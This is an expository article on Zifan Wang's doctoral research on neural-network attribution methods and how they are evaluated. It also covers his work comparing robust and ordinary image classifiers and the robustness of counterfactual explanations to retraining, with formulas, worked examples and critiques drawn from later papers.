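# Zifan Wang's early research on attribution methods and neural network explanations

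## Attribution methods and the tests used to judge them

Zifan Wang is a machine-learning researcher who finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in August 2023 under Anupam Datta and Matt Fredrikson. According to his list of *Publications*, he has since turned to the safety of language models. In his doctoral work, much of it collected in the thesis *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models* (2023), he studied which parts of an image a neural network uses to classify it and whether people would use the same parts.

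An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. High accuracy on test photographs does not show how the network made its predictions. In Wang's example, a network that learns to label cats may rely on the cat's face and eyes, or on the blanket and couch behind the cat. Either gives the right label on the training pictures, but only the face and eyes are likely to work when the cat is in a new setting.

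An attribution gives each input feature (for an image, each pixel) a score for how much that feature contributed to the network's output. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the image. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Faithfulness is much harder to check than whether a heatmap looks sensible, and most of the field's arguments are about how to check it.

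### Attributions from gradients

Write $x$ for the input, a list of pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $f_y(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $y$. The saliency map is the gradient of that score:

$$S(x)=\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

The $j$-th entry of the gradient is the rate at which the class score rises as pixel $j$ gets brighter and every other pixel stays fixed. The gradient describes the score only very close to $x$, so it can be misleading. For example, the one-feature function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ rises until the feature reaches 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output isn't zero.

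Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, gets around flat stretches by averaging over a whole path:

$$IG_j(x)=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y\big(b+t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, a reference input that is often a black image. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $b+t(x-b)$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and multiplying it by $x_j-b_j$ converts that rate into an amount of change in the output. In the toy function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals $f(2)-f(0)$. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

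A drawback of integrated gradients is that its scores depend on the choice of baseline $b$. If $b$ is black, a pixel that is black in the image gets a score of zero no matter how the network uses it. Wang gives the example of handwritten digits on a black background, where a network could be using faint background noise and integrated gradients would give that noise very little credit.

Saliency maps also tend to look like static. Smooth Gradient, from *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives it in this form:

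$$SG(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies and $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th copy. Each pixel's noise is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ (the identity matrix $I$ expresses the independence). The resulting pictures are cleaner, but Wang concludes that Smooth Gradient amounts to the saliency map of a different, smoothed network. He leaves it out of the thesis's measurements because he wants to describe the original network.

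### Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and counterfactuals

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat, and the shortest way across it is along its normal vector, the direction at right angles to it. The classifier's gradient points along this vector everywhere, so a saliency map also shows the boundary's orientation. Most image networks are linear only within separate regions of the input space, and their boundaries consist of many flat pieces. The gradient at an input may be at right angles to the extension of a piece other than the nearest one. Wang's boundary-based attributions therefore start from the nearest boundary.

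An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly so that the network's prediction changes. A person still sees a cat, and the network now returns some other class. To make "slightly" precise, researchers allow any altered input $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

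The loss $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The inner step searches for the altered image with the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this highest loss over images $x$ with correct labels $y$. A network trained this way, so that small changes to the input do not change its prediction, is called robust, and other networks are called ordinary. Wang notes that the protection is empirical, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

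A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would have received a different decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the same application with a higher income would have passed. Geometrically, this is similar to an adversarial example, since both lie just across a decision boundary. Unlike an adversarial example, a counterfactual may take time to act on. The applicant may spend a year raising her income, and by then the bank may have retrained its network and shifted the boundary.

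### Removal tests

The most common way to test an attribution is to change the input according to its scores and measure how the model's output changes. A deletion test removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and records how fast the class score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order. In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) argued that these two tests measure different properties, which they called necessity and sufficiency, after the terms in logic. A feature is necessary if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if it alone produces the prediction.

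Their toy model returns the larger of two features, $\max(x_1,x_2)$, and ignores a third. All three features equal 1, and removal sets a feature to 0. Three imaginary attributions rank the features differently:

| Attribution | Scores for $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Output after each deletion | Output after each insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| A2 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
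| A3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

A1 gives its top score to the feature the model doesn't use, and A2 to a feature that matters. Deletion can't distinguish them because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is necessary, since each can replace the other. Insertion shows A1's error at the first step, when adding its top feature leaves the output unchanged.

For real images, Wang and colleagues measured necessity as the average class score left over during deletion:

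$$N=\frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\max(R_m-y_b,\,0)$$

$M$ is the number of pixels with positive scores, $R_m$ is the class score after the top $m$ of them are removed, and $y_b$ is the class score of the blank image. A lower value of this measure is better. The sufficiency measure tracks the class score as pixels are inserted, so higher is better.

Both measures use only the order of the scores, so Wang and coauthors added a proportionality measure to check their sizes. In the model $2x_1+x_2$, with both inputs at 1, any attribution that scores $x_1$ above $x_2$ gets the order right, but only scores in a two-to-one ratio describe the model correctly. The proportionality measure removes inputs that hold a given share of the total score, once from the top of the ranking and separately from the bottom, and compares the two outputs. They should match, because equal shares of the score should account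 for equal changes in the output.

The experiments used 9,600 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and a standard network called VGG16. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the layers, did relatively well at ranking pixels by necessity. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's inner layers, did relatively well at ranking them by sufficiency. The saliency map, integrated gradients and Smooth Gradient had a slight edge in proportionality for necessity. No method was best on both necessity and sufficiency.

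So the choice depends on the question. Suppose a network that detects stop signs has learned to rely on the pole. If the pole is necessary, the network will miss signs without poles, which is dangerous. If the pole is merely sufficient, the network will report stop signs at bare poles, which is less harmful here.

Every test of this kind has a weakness, though, because it can't really remove a pixel and has to put something else in its place. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. This happens even in a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, which favours attributions that multiply the gradient by the input. Adding random noise to the pixel changes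 the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value, which favours the plain saliency map.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a worrying reason. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike anything in the training data. None of the common fills both removed the information and left a natural-looking picture. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still scores methods by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, and does so with two kinds of fill because the outcome is sensitive to such settings.

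### Box tests

The other common test measures what share of the attribution's positive score falls inside a rectangle that people drew around the object. If the pixels inside the box hold 6 units and the pixels outside hold 4, the result is 0.6. The size of the box strongly affects the result, since a heatmap that gave every pixel the same positive score would get a result equal to the box's share of the picture.

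The result of a box test depends on both whether the network relies on the object and whether the attribution is faithful. If the network identifies cats by their blankets, a faithful attribution will score badly, while a method that simply traces the most prominent object will score well. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. In his thesis, Wang first picks attributions that he can defend as faithful on other grounds, then uses their agreement with the box, which he calls locality, to compare networks.

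### Score-CAM

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), with Haofan Wang as first author and Zifan Wang as second, introduced an attribution method and applied both kinds of test to it. A convolutional layer's representation of an image, meaning the activity the image produces there, consists of many small grids called activation maps. Each map records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Score-CAM enlarges each map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions with high activity stay visible. The network then computes a score for the class in question from each masked image. Score-CAM normalises these scores, uses them to weight the maps and adds the weighted maps together to produce the attribution.

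On 2,000 ImageNet images, masking with Score-CAM heatmaps lowered the class score by 31.5% on average, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM, which weights activation maps by gradients. The class score rose for 30.6% of images with Score-CAM and 19.6% with Grad-CAM. Score-CAM also did better on deletion (0.077 vs. 0.089, lower is better) and insertion (0.386 vs. 0.357, higher is better). In a test on 500 images, 63.7% of Score-CAM's attribution fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 44.7% for integrated gradients.

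The first two of those measures can give good scores to a heatmap that explains nothing. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built "Fake-CAM", a heatmap that equals 1 everywhere except for a single zero in the top-left corner. Masking an image with Fake-CAM leaves it almost unchanged, so on VGG16 the class score fell by only 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, and rose for 45.51% of images, compared with 24.75%. The criticism is limited because Fake-CAM did much worse than Score-CAM on deletion and also did worse on insertion. The original Score-CAM experiment also blanked half of the pixels, which would have made the trick less effective.

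Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) reported stronger evidence against Score-CAM in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a network with some connections fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. A faithful attribution should leave that strip empty. Score-CAM put 19.9% of its heatmap there on one set of test images and 18.5% on another, measured by the norm (the square root of the summed squares of the scores). Score-CAM probably does this because it gives each activation map one weight for its whole area, so an active region is highlighted even if no later layer uses it. HiResCAM, a variant with a separate weight for each location, put nothing in the strip. This evidence is better than any removal test can provide because the right answer is known by construction.

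By the time he wrote his thesis, Wang had dropped all CAM-based methods, including his own. He set them aside there in one sentence, because "there is no faithfulness justification for CAM-based methods".

### The dispute over faithfulness

What would count as a justification? Wang uses two standards. One is a randomisation check: replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and the attribution ought to change. Score-CAM passes that one. The other is a measure called infidelity:

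$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big(A(x)^{\top}\epsilon-(f_y(x+\epsilon)-f_y(x))\big)^2\Big]$$

The attribution $A(x)$ predicts that shifting the pixels by $\epsilon$ will change the output by $A(x)^{\top}\epsilon$, and the formula averages the squared error of that prediction over random shifts. The saliency map is optimal by this measure as the shifts approach zero. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but Wang acknowledges that it is not optimal over the path it covers and says he uses it because the optimal version would take too much computation.

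Other researchers use other standards. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several ways of measuring faithfulness that are not equivalent. One tests whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients always passes this test because it satisfies completeness.

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the theory and found no generally accepted condition that is sufficient to show a method is faithful. The existing principles are necessary conditions, so a method that breaks one is suspect, but a method that satisfies them all may still be unfaithful. One group of principles requires an attribution to account for every effect in the network and to divide each effect only among the features that take part in it. Of fourteen methods that theorists have checked against this group, six pass, including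 integrated gradients. Grad-CAM fails, and so does the gradient multiplied by the input, which is the version of the saliency map that *Interpreting Interpretations* had scored.

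## Proofs and experiments comparing ordinary and robust image classifiers

There was no agreed test of whether an attribution is faithful, so in much of his doctoral work Wang kept the attribution method fixed and changed the network. Saliency maps for ordinary networks look like static, while those for robust networks look more like the object in the image. Wang and his coauthors tried to explain this difference first by frequencies and later by decision boundaries.

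### Frequencies

An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are the broad changes in brightness that make up large shapes, and high frequencies are fine texture and noise. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attribution called Occluded Frequency. It removes one frequency from an image, turns the rest back into pixels and measures how much the class score falls.

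Wang and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The lowest frequency mattered most in every network. Middle and high frequencies also mattered to the ordinary network, but their scores were close to zero in the robust ones. They concluded that robust networks resist attacks because they rely less on high frequencies, which attacks alter.

Their argument that attacks prefer high frequencies starts from a proof:

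$$\|x-x'\|_1\ \ge\ |X_0-X'_0|$$

The left side adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, and $X_0$ is the coefficient of the lowest frequency. They infer that an attacker needs larger pixel changes to alter low frequencies than high ones. But the same bound holds for every frequency, so it gives an attacker no reason to prefer high ones. In an image of two pixels, the low-frequency coefficient is the sum of the pixels and the high-frequency coefficient is their difference. Changing the pixels by (1, 1) moves the low coefficient by 2, and changing them by (1, −1) moves the high coefficient by 2. The pixel changes add up to 2 in both cases.

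They also measured how four attacks changed 200 images and found the largest changes at middle and high frequencies. However, their measure divides each change by the original coefficient, which is small at high frequencies in natural images. A change of 1 is 1% of a coefficient of 100 but 50% of a coefficient of 2, so an attack that spread its changes evenly would seem to change high frequencies most.

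The occlusion result depends on the dataset, though not on either argument. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. On these datasets, ordinary networks already relied mostly on low frequencies, and adversarial training changed the scores across the whole frequency range. Maiya and colleagues call the earlier conclusion incorrect, although their own CIFAR-10 measurements show the same shift towards low frequencies. Shrinking the larger images didn't remove the difference between datasets, so image size alone can't explain it. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the frequencies of an attack depend on the network's own bias as well as the dataset. The CIFAR-10 finding therefore holds, but it is not a general explanation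 of robustness.

### Gradients and the nearest boundary

The second explanation grew out of work on a different kind of attack, which leaves the prediction alone and changes the heatmap. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, call an attribution $A$ robust at $x$ if, for every $x'$ within some distance $\delta$,

$$\|A(x')-A(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x'-x\|$$

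A small $\lambda$ means that similar images get similar heatmaps. For a saliency map, this requires the gradient to change slowly, so the class score must not curve much near the image. The authors therefore penalized the largest curvature during training. For use without retraining, they recommended smoothing methods such as Smooth Gradient, and proved that adding more noise lowers Smooth Gradient's bound on $\lambda$.

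Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, used the same condition to explain why robust networks have clearer maps. ("Normal" refers to the normal vector.) They argue that the normal of the nearest decision boundary is the right explanation of a decision, because it is the shortest way to change it. Their Proposition 1 bounds how far the saliency map $S(x)$ can be from this normal $n$, where $x'$ is the nearest point on the boundary:

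$$\|n-S(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

The authors prove the bound in one step, by setting $n$ equal to the gradient at $x'$ and applying the definition of a robust attribution to $x$ and $x'$. The bound supports their explanation only if its right-hand side is smaller in robust networks. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the right-hand side, but robust training also moves the boundary further away, which increases it. The authors' search found an average distance of 0.55 in the ordinary ImageNet network and 2.62 in a robust one, so $\lambda$ would have to fall almost fivefold before the bound became tighter.

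Theorem 1 is about randomised smoothing, which makes a network more robust by taking its most common prediction over many noisy copies of the input. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradients at the input and at the nearest adversarial example differ by at most roughly a constant divided by $\sigma$. The theorem covers only one-layer networks of the form $\max(0, w\cdot x)$. Every gradient of such a network is a multiple of the same vector $w$, so the theorem only limits differences in length. In deep networks the gradient also changes direction. This is the problem the authors set out to solve, and they rely on experiments for deep networks.

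They also proposed two attribution methods that use the boundary directly. The Boundary-based Saliency Map is the gradient at the nearest adversarial example instead of at the image. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses the nearest adversarial example as the baseline instead of a black image.

A small example shows what this changes. Suppose a network has two features and the score

$$f(x)=1+x_1-3\max(0,\,x_2-1)$$

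and its prediction changes where $f=0$. At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 2. The second feature has no effect until it exceeds 1, so the saliency map is (1, 0). Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero never crosses that threshold and also gives (1, 0). Both methods give the first feature all the credit.

But the nearest boundary point is (0.65, 1.55), where the normal is (1, −3), so the smallest change that flips the decision mostly raises the second feature. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients follows the line from that point back to the input. The first feature rises by 0.35 with a gradient of 1, so its score is 0.35. The second falls by 1.05, with a gradient of −3 for the first 0.55 and zero afterwards, so its score is 1.65. The scores add up to 2, the full change in $f$.

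The saliency map is accurate here, since a tiny change to the second feature has no effect, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients assigns most of the attribution to the second feature because that feature's low value keeps the input from crossing the nearest boundary.

The definitions fit this example because it has a single score, but an ImageNet network has a score for each class. The boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal, so its normal is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The new attributions use only the score of the original class. Suppose class A scores $x_1+x_2$ and class B scores $x_2$. The boundary is at $x_1=0$ and its normal is (1, 0), but the gradient of A's score is (1, 1). The second feature gets as much credit as the first, even though it raises both scores equally and can't affect the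 decision.

### Tests of the boundary explanation

Finding the exact nearest boundary is too slow for large networks, so Wang and colleagues ran three attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. The attacks found one for 72% of images on the ordinary ImageNet network and 74% on the main robust one. For the other images, they used the last point the first attack reached, which had not crossed a boundary.

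Wang and his coauthors tested 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images whose bounding boxes covered less than 80% of the picture. The average distance between integrated gradients and its boundary-based version was 17.07 in the ordinary network and 0.69 in the robust one. For the saliency map and its boundary-based version, the average distances were 8.48 and 0.41. Two other robust networks, trained against a different kind of perturbation, also had much smaller distances than the ordinary one.

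These large falls may not show that the vectors point in more similar directions, because the distance between two vectors also depends on their lengths. The vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) are at right angles, as are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but the first pair is 14.1 apart and the second is 0.14 apart. Adversarial training discourages scores that change quickly near the training images, so a robust network should have smaller gradients. The paper's appendix mentions rescaling for drawing heatmaps and for one of the box measures, but not for these distances. If the authors didn't rescale the vectors before measuring, smaller gradients alone could account for much of the fall. Cosine distance ignores length, so it would have shown whether the directions became more similar, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* had used it a year earlier.

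The box tests avoid this problem, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the share inside the box unchanged:

| Attribution | Share in the box, ordinary network | Share in the box, robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
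| Smooth Gradient | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Every method did better on the robust network. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients on both networks, though Smooth Gradient matched it on the ordinary one. The Boundary-based Saliency Map did no better than the plain saliency map. This is a problem for the theory, because if the normal of the nearest boundary were the best explanation of a decision, using it should help most on the ordinary network, where the plain gradient is supposed to miss it. Wang and colleagues reply that an attribution has to combine several boundaries.

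Boundary-based Integrated Gradients also has a more practical advantage, which is that users don't have to choose a baseline colour. One test image contains a black dog and a white dog, and the network predicts "Labrador retriever". With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the black dog little credit regardless of how much the network relies on it. The boundary-based version gave the black dog more credit than the white one, and a follow-up experiment with altered images supported this result.

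In the ordinary network, positive scores made up 87% of the new method's total absolute score within the box, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. The high figure probably results largely from how the method picks its baseline, although the authors suggest that a baseline on the boundary filters out noise. An attack moves each pixel in whichever direction lowers the class score, so moving back to the original image will tend to raise it. In a linear classifier, no pixel would get a negative score, inside the box or outside it.

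### Locality

In his thesis, Wang used these attributions to ask whether better networks rely on the features that people would use, which he calls feature alignment. His measure of it, locality, combines two shares. Precision is the share used in the box tests above. Recall is the share of the score inside the box that is positive, again counting negative scores by their size. If the box holds scores of +6 and −2 and the rest of the picture holds +4, precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/8. Locality is their harmonic mean:

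$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.6\times0.75}{0.6+0.75}\approx0.67$$

He measured locality in five ordinary networks, using 1,000 images. The networks' accuracy on the full ImageNet test set ranged from 58.1% for SqueezeNet, a small older design, to 81.1% for a Vision Transformer, a newer design that uses attention instead of convolutions. Locality did not clearly improve as accuracy rose.

He then tested robust versions of four of the five networks, because no robust SqueezeNet was available. All four had higher locality than every ordinary network, whether he used the saliency map, integrated gradients or Boundary-based Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest for integrated gradients.

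The comparison between robust and ordinary networks is the strongest result in this line of work, because it pairs networks of the same design and holds across three attributions. Wang also reports that locality rises with the degree of robustness, which he measured as accuracy under attack. That accuracy ranged from 25.92% for VGG16 to 43.04% for the best transformer. The evidence for this trend is weaker, because locality rose with two of the attributions but barely with the saliency map, and the four networks compared differ in design as well as in robustness.

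The flat result for accuracy is also less informative than it looks. Wang included a network with random weights, and neither the saliency map nor integrated gradients clearly separated it from the trained ones. The ordinary networks' locality was close to 0.5. A map of random noise would have a recall of about 0.5, and a precision of about 0.5 if the box covered half the picture. But a network that picks the right class out of a thousand for most photographs must be using features that an untrained network doesn't use. So either the trained networks use features outside the box, or these maps are too noisy to show which features they use.

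Wang prefers the first reading. He argues that noisy maps on ordinary networks are faithful, and that these networks rely on the wrong features. He also argues that readers should distrust an explanation of such a network if it looks much sharper than the faithful ones. He recommends training a robust network and warns against techniques that only make the maps look better.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which presents sharper maps on ordinary networks as a merit of boundary-based attributions. Wang notes in the thesis that Boundary-based Integrated Gradients looks sharper than the other two on an ordinary network, so by his own advice this method deserves suspicion. His defence is that the method satisfies completeness and its maps change when he randomises the network's weights. But integrated gradients satisfies completeness with any baseline, and Score-CAM also passed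 the randomisation check, so neither point shows that the sharper map is more accurate.

### Other explanations of clearer gradients

Even if gradients in robust networks do match boundary normals, this doesn't explain why those normals look like objects. A linear classifier's gradient matches its boundary's normal perfectly at every input, but nothing guarantees that this normal looks like a cat.

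Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, have an answer. Realistic images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold. Some small changes lead along the manifold to another realistic image, and others lead off it, towards pictures that no camera would take. Split the gradient $g$ into a part along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. If tiny random noise $u$ has an off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$, then

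$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u_{\text{off}})^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)^2\big]}=\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

The left side is the network's sensitivity to off-manifold noise divided by its sensitivity to all the noise. The right side is the fraction of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. A network that is insensitive to unrealistic changes therefore has gradients that lie along realistic ones.

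They then divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier contains only signal, because changing the distractor can't change the probability of any class. To explain why robust training would bring a network closer to this ideal, they point out that it penalises sensitivity in every direction. The network still has to classify real images, so it can lose sensitivity only where sensitivity doesn't help it tell the classes apart.

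In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, networks from three kinds of robust training were all less sensitive off the manifold. This property correlated with how closely a network's gradients resembled those of a model trained to generate images. The link between signal and what looks right to people remains a hypothesis, but this account explains why the gradients resemble objects, which Wang's proofs do not. Srinivas and colleagues also identify a regime of weak robustness, one close to the ideal classifier, and one of "excessive robustness." If they are right, more robustness may not keep improving the maps, which makes Wang's trend less secure.

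Their theory also raises a problem for locality. They note that when a dataset has many varied classes, the background can carry information about the class, as water does for boats, and there may be no distractor at all. An ideal ImageNet classifier might then use pixels outside the box, which locality would penalise.

Wang concludes that robustness is necessary for feature alignment but probably not sufficient. He took a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness and gave it noisy pictures based on an image of an anchor. It labelled them 4, 6 and 9, and small changes to the pictures did not alter those labels. The guarantee ensures only that nearby inputs get the same label. The network has no way to reject a picture that shows no digit, and its regions for each digit extend indefinitely beyond the training data. Wang proposed a network that abstains when an input is far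 from every class it has learned, but he had tried this only on small examples.

Later evidence on whether models with more human-like vision are more robust is mixed. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, some of which measure similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant link with accuracy under the two stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including several that test whether a model classifies objects by shape instead of texture. The study did not measure attributions, so it doesn't contradict the locality results, but it suggests that robust networks resemble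 people in particular respects, such as relying on shape, and that high locality is poor evidence of a broader resemblance.

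## Retraining experiments on counterfactual explanations

Retraining a network can invalidate an earlier counterfactual explanation. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income minus half of their debt is at least 40 (in thousands). An applicant who earns 42 and owes 10 scores 37, so the bank refuses her and tells her to earn 45. A year later she applies again, earning 45 and still owing 10. But the bank has since retrained its model, which now subtracts 0.6 of the debt instead of half. She scores 39, and the bank refuses her again.

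If the bank had told her to earn 47, she would have scored 41 under the new rule and got the loan. In a linear model like this one, aiming further past the boundary gives a safety margin. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2022), Black, Wang and colleagues investigated whether the same advice works for neural networks. Emily Black and Wang contributed equally to the paper.

### Failure rates after retraining

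For each of six datasets, they trained a base network and generated counterfactuals for records held out from training. They then trained 100 more networks from new random starts, and another 100 from the original start with one training record fewer. The architecture and training settings stayed the same. Their measure of inconsistency, the invalidation rate, is the share of retrained networks that give the counterfactual a different class:

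$$IV(x_c)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\mathbf{1}\{F(x_c;\theta')\neq F(x_c;\theta)\}\big]$$

Here $x_c$ is the counterfactual, $F$ is the predicted class, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the base network and a retrained one.

Three of the datasets concern credit: German Credit, Taiwanese Credit and HELOC (applications for home-equity credit lines). The others are medical: brain recordings labelled for seizures, fetal heart recordings (CTG) and doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

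The comparison covered five existing ways of finding counterfactuals. Two minimise the size of the change, measured either as the sum of the changes to each feature ($\ell_1$) or as straight-line distance ($\ell_2$). PGD is an attack for making adversarial examples, which the authors ran with a growing limit until the prediction flipped. The methods of Van Looveren and Klaise and of Pawelczyk and colleagues also try to keep the counterfactual similar to real data. Each cell gives the average failure rate with one record fewer, then with a new random start:

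| Dataset | Smallest $\ell_1$ | Smallest $\ell_2$ | PGD | Van Looveren | Pawelczyk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 41%, 56% | 36%, 56% | 28%, 61% | 25%, 40% | 20%, 35% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 30%, 78% | 27%, 72% | 4%, 24% | 29%, 53% | 2%, 20% |
| HELOC | 30%, 43% | 55%, 61% | 4%, 11% | 25%, 34% | 5%, 15% |
| Seizure | – | 64%, 77% | 94%, 94% | 48%, 54% | 16%, 11% |
| CTG | 7%, 29% | 48%, 49% | 4%, 9% | 11%, 18% | 0%, 6% |
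| Warfarin | 44%, 35% | 35%, 30% | 10%, 12% | 26%, 25% | 2%, 1% |

These are high rates for such small changes. The Taiwanese Credit networks were trained on 22,500 records, and retraining without just one of them invalidated 27% of the smallest-$\ell_2$ counterfactuals on average.

Comparisons between columns are less reliable, because some methods often found no counterfactual. Pawelczyk's method found one for only 14% of the Taiwanese Credit records and 38% of the German ones, so its low failure rates may partly reflect easier cases. The paper omits the $\ell_1$ method on Seizure because it rarely succeeded, but its success rate there was also 14%, the same as Pawelczyk's method on Taiwanese Credit.

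### Distance from the original input

Earlier researchers proved that, in linear models, counterfactuals further from the original input fail less often on average. But in a neural network, moving a counterfactual away from one flat piece of the decision boundary may bring it closer to another.

Black and colleagues proved that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer. They considered a point and two pieces of the boundary, where the shortest line from the point to the plane of each piece ends on the piece itself. Under this condition, there is another point that is at least as far from one piece as the first point is, but lies on the other piece, where the slightest shift could change its class.

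The proof constructs this point in two moves. Suppose the pieces lie along $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$, and the starting point is (1, 2). A small step away from the first piece leads to (1.1, 2). Moving from there straight to the second piece leads to (1.1, 0), which lies on the second piece and is further from the first than the starting point was.

The second move leaves the distance to the first piece unchanged only because the pieces are at right angles. The appendix states this condition, but the theorem in the main text omits it. At smaller angles the first move has to be longer, and its length grows without limit as the two pieces approach the same plane. The paper concludes that distance is a universally good guide only in linear models.

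Points like this exist near almost any bent boundary, so the theorem doesn't show how often a search for counterfactuals will land on one. The experiments are more informative. On Taiwanese Credit, both PGD and the $\ell_2$ method found a counterfactual for every record. The $\ell_2$ method's were 2.65 away from the original on average and failed 72% of the time after a new random start. PGD's were only 0.75 away and failed 24% of the time. (The $\ell_2$ method evidently didn't find the smallest changes, despite its aim.)

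In a linear regression, the counterfactuals' distance explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in their failure rates, depending on the dataset. A straight line would miss a threshold, so failures could still drop sharply beyond a certain distance.

Later evidence supports these findings. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared a simple nearest-neighbour method with methods designed to survive retraining on four tabular datasets. Its counterfactuals were about as far from people's original data as those from the other methods, but on three of the datasets they survived 12 to 18 percentage points less often.

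### Stable Neighbor Search

Black, Wang and their coauthors proposed looking for points where the network's output is high and changes slowly. Suppose the network gives the desired class a probability of 0.9 and the decision boundary is at 0.5. If the probability can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 0.4 units away. If it can change by 10 per unit, the boundary could be only 0.04 units away, even though the network is just as confident.

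They supported this idea with a second theorem, about retraining only the last layer. It concerns $\chi$, the gradient of the output averaged along the line from zero to the input, as in integrated gradients:

$$\|\chi(x;w)-\chi(x;w')\|\le K\Big[s\,\|w-\lambda w'\|+\tfrac12\|w\|+\tfrac14\Delta\Big]$$

The old and new last-layer weights, $w$ and $w'$, are at most $\Delta$ apart. $K$ limits how fast the previous layer's output can change along the line. The slope of the function that turns the network's score into a probability is $s$, which is close to zero when the network is confident. The ratio of the new slope to the old one is $\lambda$.

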